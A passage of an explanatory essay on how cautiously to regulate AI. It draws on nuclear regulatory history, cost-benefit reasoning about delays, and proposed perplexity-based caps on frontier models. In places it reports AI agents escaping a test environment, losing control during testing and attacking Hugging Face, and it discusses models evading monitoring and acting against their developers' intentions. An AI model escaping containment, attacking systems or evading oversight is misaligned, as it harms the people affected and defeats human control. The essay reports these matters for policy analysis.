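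|---|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | 0.006 percentage points | 85 years |
| $1.8 trillion | 0.05 points | 9 years |
| $10.8 trillion | 0.3 points | 19 months |
| 62 million lives | 0.8 points | 8 months |

Even on the most optimistic view of AI's benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by one percentage point. Smaller disasters are much harder to justify a delay for. Under the most sceptical growth forecast, a year's delay to prevent a cyberattack that did $500 billion of damage would be justified only if it cut the probability of the attack by 40 percentage points. Under the other two forecasts, no reduction would be enough. A long halt therefore makes sense only as protection against an extreme catastrophe, and anyone who thinks such a catastrophe is impossible should regard the halt as an overcorrection.

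The rule leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **The delay may not reduce the risk.** Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military, or algorithms might keep improving and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends.
- **It may last longer than planned.** If a one-year pause has a 10% chance of turning into a 50-year one, the expected delay is almost six years.
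- **People learn while they wait.** A delay has option value, meaning that it keeps a choice open until more is known. Launching a dangerous system may not be reversible.
- **AI might prevent other catastrophes,** such as pandemics, and a delay would leave people exposed to them for longer.
- **Future generations count for nothing** in the figures above. Including them would favour delay if it lowers the risk of extinction.
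- **The price of a life may not apply.** A figure based on small risks may be a poor guide to the loss of everyone.

### If institutions set the pace

All these calculations assume that slowing AI by a year delays its benefits by a year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

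If they are right, slowing frontier models could cost less than the growth forecasts suggest, but only in some circumstances. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test, discovering it a year late still means patients get it a year late. The delay is harmless only if other drugs are already waiting to be tested. If hospitals can test ten drugs a year and have 50 waiting, a year without new discoveries does not harm patients until the queue runs out, unless the missing drugs would have been better than those in it.

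Many uses of AI probably have such a queue. In the trial with GPT-4, the model alone did much better than the doctors who had access to it, so hospitals could gain a great deal by learning to use existing models well. AI research may have a shorter queue, because a laboratory can put a better model to work immediately. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers rejected papers written by frontier agents. If AI becomes able to do such research, a slowdown in frontier models would also delay the discoveries that might have come from them.

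Harmful uses of AI may spread faster than beneficial ones, because criminals can use it to break into computers without waiting for anything like the clinical trials a new drug needs. If so, a slowdown could postpone more harm than good for a while. But Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would rather make society more resilient to attacks than rely on limiting the models.

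They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't consider slow institutions good in themselves. They criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want faster drug testing. On their account, the most harmful overcorrection might be one that stopped hospitals, courts and transport authorities from using AI that already works, even if companies could still train new models.

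## How to set the level of caution for AI

A government that regulates AI can err by restricting a safe system, which denies people its benefits, or by permitting a dangerous one. Stricter rules make the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. The right level of caution depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how easy it would be to correct later.

### When it pays to wait

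Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and providing benefits worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing 300 of damage. Permitting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 on average, which is better than a permanent ban, worth nothing. But suppose a year's research would show whether the system is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefits of a safe system from 100 to 90. The government could then wait and permit the system only if it is safe, which would be worth 0.8 × 90, or 72 on average. The extra 52 is the option value of waiting.

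The result changes if the assumptions do:

| Situation | Permit now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research reveals whether the system is safe | 20 | 72 |
| Research reveals nothing, and the government then permits the system | 20 | 12 |
| The ban has an 80% chance of becoming permanent | 20 | 14 |
| The government can withdraw a dangerous system after only 30 of damage | 74 | 72 |

Waiting is better only if people learn something in the meantime and can lift the ban afterwards. If they can withdraw a dangerous system before it does much damage, they may as well permit it and learn from experience. Many uses of AI are like this. For example, a hospital can stop using a bad diagnostic tool. The case for waiting is much stronger when a system could cause extinction or when its weights would be released, because nobody can reverse extinction or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

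Nuclear history gives us reason to worry that temporary bans will become permanent. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) observe that regulations tend to be harder to change than people expect. Lost skills also return slowly. According to Pielke, building the Vogtle nuclear plant meant training roughly 30,000 workers who had never built one, and its suppliers had to relearn how to make parts to nuclear standards.

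### Can a regulatory ratchet run backwards?

The United States has been trying to loosen its nuclear rules since 2024, which gives some idea of how long a correction takes. The ADVANCE Act of that year made only modest changes. It capped some fees, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still recover its budget from the companies it regulates, so an applicant for a combined licence pays $50 million to $100 million in fees before construction starts. Pielke thinks Congress is badly organised to make larger changes, because eleven committees now share the work that one joint committee did until 1977.

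President Trump went further in May 2025, with an executive order that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set clearer limits on design changes during construction. The order also called into question the linear no-threshold model and the rule that radiation exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). By late August 2026 the NRC had issued rules for a new licensing route, which it had proposed as an addition to the existing rules, not a replacement. It was still working on its proposal to delete ALARA. As of mid-July, the order had not changed the backfit rule, which still dated from July 2024.

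Other restrictions on nuclear power are older or outside the president's control. Builders still follow quality-assurance rules that date largely from the 1960s. An NRC staff study in 2010 estimated that these rules add 15 to 25% to construction costs compared with a risk-based approach. Sixteen states have passed restrictions on new nuclear plants since the 1970s. The Supreme Court upheld California's in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds rather than safety.

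A later president could also undo the reforms, since Congress has not written the limits on mid-construction changes into law. This weakens the reforms considerably, because a utility that will spend ten years building a reactor needs to know what the rules will be near the end of construction.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the reforms make nuclear power less safe. They object that the government is discarding ALARA and the linear no-threshold model without tested replacements and making the NRC less independent. They blame pressure from AI companies, which want electricity within a few years even though reactors often take ten to twenty. Some of these companies invest in the reactor developers that would supply them. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that unsafe reactors could turn the public against nuclear power for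 good.

The objection to dropping ALARA depends partly on whether very small doses of radiation do harm, which scientists have not settled. Dose limits would remain even without ALARA. The concern about the commission's independence holds either way, because a commission that relaxes its rules to power data centres could lose public trust, as the AEC did when it promoted reactors.

The NRC tried and failed to relax a rule in 1990, and its proposal on ALARA came 36 years later. Any government that wants to correct its AI rules faster than that should plan for corrections when it writes the rules.

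### A cost test for changes to work under way

Since October 1985, the NRC has had to justify most backfits, which are new requirements for plants that already have a permit or licence. *Backfitting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that the change substantially increase protection and that the benefit justify the cost. The NRC considers the change in accident risk, workers' radiation doses, the cost of downtime or delayed construction, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run. The test covers new procedures and new interpretations of old rules as well as new equipment.

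This test suits the problem of overcorrection because it examines each new requirement rather than the rules as a whole. It also makes officials count delay as a cost. The NRC is not allowed to delay a licensing decision while its staff do the analysis, whereas Texas froze data-centre approvals during its audit. In an AI version, a regulator would apply the test before changing the requirements for a data centre under construction or a model already in training.

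But someone has to estimate the benefit, and for AI that may be impossible. Suppose a rule would make a company spend $200 million retraining a model, and might prevent a cyberattack that would do $50 billion of damage. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 0.4 percentage points, but nobody knows how to measure a change that small. A regulator that had to prove that a rule's benefits exceeded its costs could seldom act on the dangers it understood least.

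The nuclear rule avoids this problem with exceptions. The NRC must order a backfit, whatever the cost, if a plant needs it for "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC itself decides what is adequate. It can also skip the analysis when a plant is breaking existing rules. A similar exception would let an AI regulator act against a possible catastrophe, but it would also let a frightened regulator impose almost anything. The test is therefore likely to limit routine new requirements better than those imposed in a panic.

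### How much risk is acceptable?

ALARA has no fixed end point. A regulator could instead state how much risk is acceptable and let companies stop there.

In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Guerra and Khlaaf describe, engineers developed a way to check whether a reactor met such a limit. They estimated how often a reactor core would melt, how often radioactivity would then escape, and how many people would fall ill or die. For example, if a core melted once in 20,000 years of operation, and one meltdown in 100 breached the containment, a reactor would have a large release of radioactivity once in 2 million years. A regulator could compare that figure with the limit.

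An AI developer could try to calculate the chance that its model helps someone make a biological weapon in the same way. Yet even nuclear engineers, who could test their pumps and valves, got parts of the calculation wrong. The 1975 study used uncertain data on equipment and left out earthquakes and ageing. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979, although regulators around the world still use its method. AI developers have much less data. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer a low estimate, so someone independent would need to check it.

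A fixed limit also ignores cost. A company already below the limit would have no duty to add a filter that cost almost nothing, while a company slightly above it might have to spend billions on a tiny improvement. The NRC's example ceiling of $5,200 per person-rem avoids both problems by limiting what a company must pay for each unit of risk it removes. That works for radiation because engineers can measure doses, but nobody has a comparable unit for the risk from an AI model.

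### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it, so old requirements don't survive through neglect. Expiry dates are particularly attractive for AI because legal definitions go out of date so quickly. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which never became law but would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months of the vote, the Chinese company DeepSeek built one of the world's best models on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

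Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw a similar problem with laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The problem was that companies were already finding other ways to improve their models. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update such definitions, since amending a law can take many months. They praise the review procedures in the EU's AI Act but point out that some of its core definitions are fixed. For example, the act regulates models rather than companies, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

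Expiry dates do not always work. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) recounts that Congress suspended some taxes on internet commerce for three years in 1998, then made some of the suspensions permanent in 2015. A good rule could also lapse because lawmakers are deadlocked. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a company that disliked a rule might only have to wait. A scheduled review that leaves the rule in force until officials decide would prevent accidental lapses, but it would put much less pressure on them to remove rules.

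### Reporting incidents

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nobody had collected the reports of stuck valves that could have warned the operators. An AI regulator that received reports of escaped agents or failed safeguards could spot a pattern before it led to a disaster.

Such reporting can take little effort. Under a rule proposed during the Biden administration, companies building the most advanced models would have had to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected their weights. Winter and Bullock estimate this would have meant one email every few months from each of about five companies. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report dangers. California's AI law covers only some staff, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks,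 so an engineer on another team might have to rely on weaker protections.

Companies may still have good reason to stay quiet. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A company that expects to be sued over its incidents may not look as hard for them. Published reports can also cause undue alarm if they leave out the number of tests, since 80 failures in ten million tests is a far lower rate than 80 in a thousand.

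Winter and Bullock propose that companies send sensitive details to the government in confidence and publish the rest. This would make companies less reluctant to share information, but secrecy also has risks. The US Atomic Energy Commission damaged its reputation by trying to keep its emergency cooling tests quiet.

### Rules for uses, or for the technology?

An essay in The Spectator Australia argues that governments should regulate AI through the existing rules for each industry, as they did with electricity. Governments put electrical safety into building codes and product standards. The essay argues that a Department of Electricity set up in 1900 to write one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters would have had a hopeless task. In nuclear energy, by contrast, a single agency controlled everything, and the essay says many energy analysts blame that centralisation for the slowdown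 in new plants. The essay equally opposes special favours for technology companies, and criticises officials for letting Uber ignore taxi licensing laws because customers booked through an app.

The essay's account of nuclear power leaves out the many delays caused by courts, states and other federal agencies. Having too many authorities caused trouble, as did having a powerful central one. Electricity is an imperfect example of regulating uses, because state commissions also controlled the utilities that generated it.

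Rules on how AI is used make sense when the harm depends on the use, as when a hospital's AI misses a tumour or an employer's AI rejects qualified applicants. They also let a government restrict one risky application without holding back the rest. But they would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before anyone had bought or used the product. And if a model has a dangerous flaw, it is much cheaper for the developer to fix it once than for thousands of customers to guard against it separately. The essay mostly dismisses such dangers as science fiction.

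### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to act later. Their strategy depends on four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and this could start within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what the risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
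4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight.

They would therefore spend heavily on hiring experts, testing models and protecting model weights from theft. They argue that, because the stakes are so high, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could still be worth paying for, as long as it does not slow innovation. They accept that overregulating nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. But they add that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so the lesson cannot be that governments should never regulate.

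Heavy rules may arrive just after an accident, when people are most frightened. Winter and Bullock argue that a well-informed government can respond less harshly. Three Mile Island partly supports them, since better information about stuck valves might have prevented the accident. But the NRC was already a specialist regulator in 1979, and it still imposed hundreds of new requirements. Germany is an even harder case for their argument. Three days after the Fukushima disaster began, Merkel's government suspended the life extensions it had granted nuclear plants, although nothing about those plants had changed, so more expertise might not have made any difference.

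Another of their suggestions, the if-then commitment, deals with fear more directly. Officials write a rule in advance, and it takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require a company to suspend any model that breaks into outside computers until independent evaluators have investigated. Officials would settle the length and terms of the suspension while everyone was calm. Legislators could still go further after a disaster, but they would start from an existing plan.

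Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that a government with more power to regulate will find more reasons to use it. They want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. Most of their proposals would give officials information rather than authority over companies. But an agency that takes the blame for accidents and not for lost benefits still has reason to ask for more authority later.

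The strategy may also have less time than they hoped. They wrote in April 2026 that a moratorium on building data centres had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. In July, New York's governor imposed a moratorium on the largest data centres.

### Limits that rise with safeguards

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different approach on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, and had lost ground to competitors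 as a result. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A similar limit might have helped the nuclear industry, which moved to large reactors before engineers knew that a meltdown in one could breach its containment. A cap on reactor size that rose as tests succeeded would have delayed the larger plants by some years, but the delay might have cost utilities little, because those plants did not bring the expected savings.

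OpenAI prefers to measure its models by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, which is a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. OpenAI's chief scientist expects the next big change at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

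The scientist Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should not cross common limits until their monitoring of AI met a concrete milestone. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he had written in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his own company's figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix gives the details in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

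- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a cap could have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Companies can cheat.** A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
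- **It may encourage a riskier method.** Companies that could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results directly. This problem looks fairly easy to solve. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that an independent body could create a shared set of test data.

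Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the cap is in force, so AI could improve very suddenly if a company broke the agreement or everyone lifted the cap at once. They still support a cap, because it would allow more time and companies could fix the cap's weaknesses later.

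Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap might slow AI progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. If that held for the leading companies under a cap, progress that now takes a year would take almost two, with an uncertainty range of about 16 months to nearly three years. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply exactly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

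Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. These measures would close some of the gaps in a cap on perplexity, though they would be harder to define.

Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to decide when to raise the limit. The companies have not said what "adequate safeguards" or a "concrete milestone" would be. If they never agree on a standard, a limit meant to rise could stay unchanged for decades, as many nuclear rules did. If each company decides for itself that it has met the standard, the limit will restrain only the most cautious of them.
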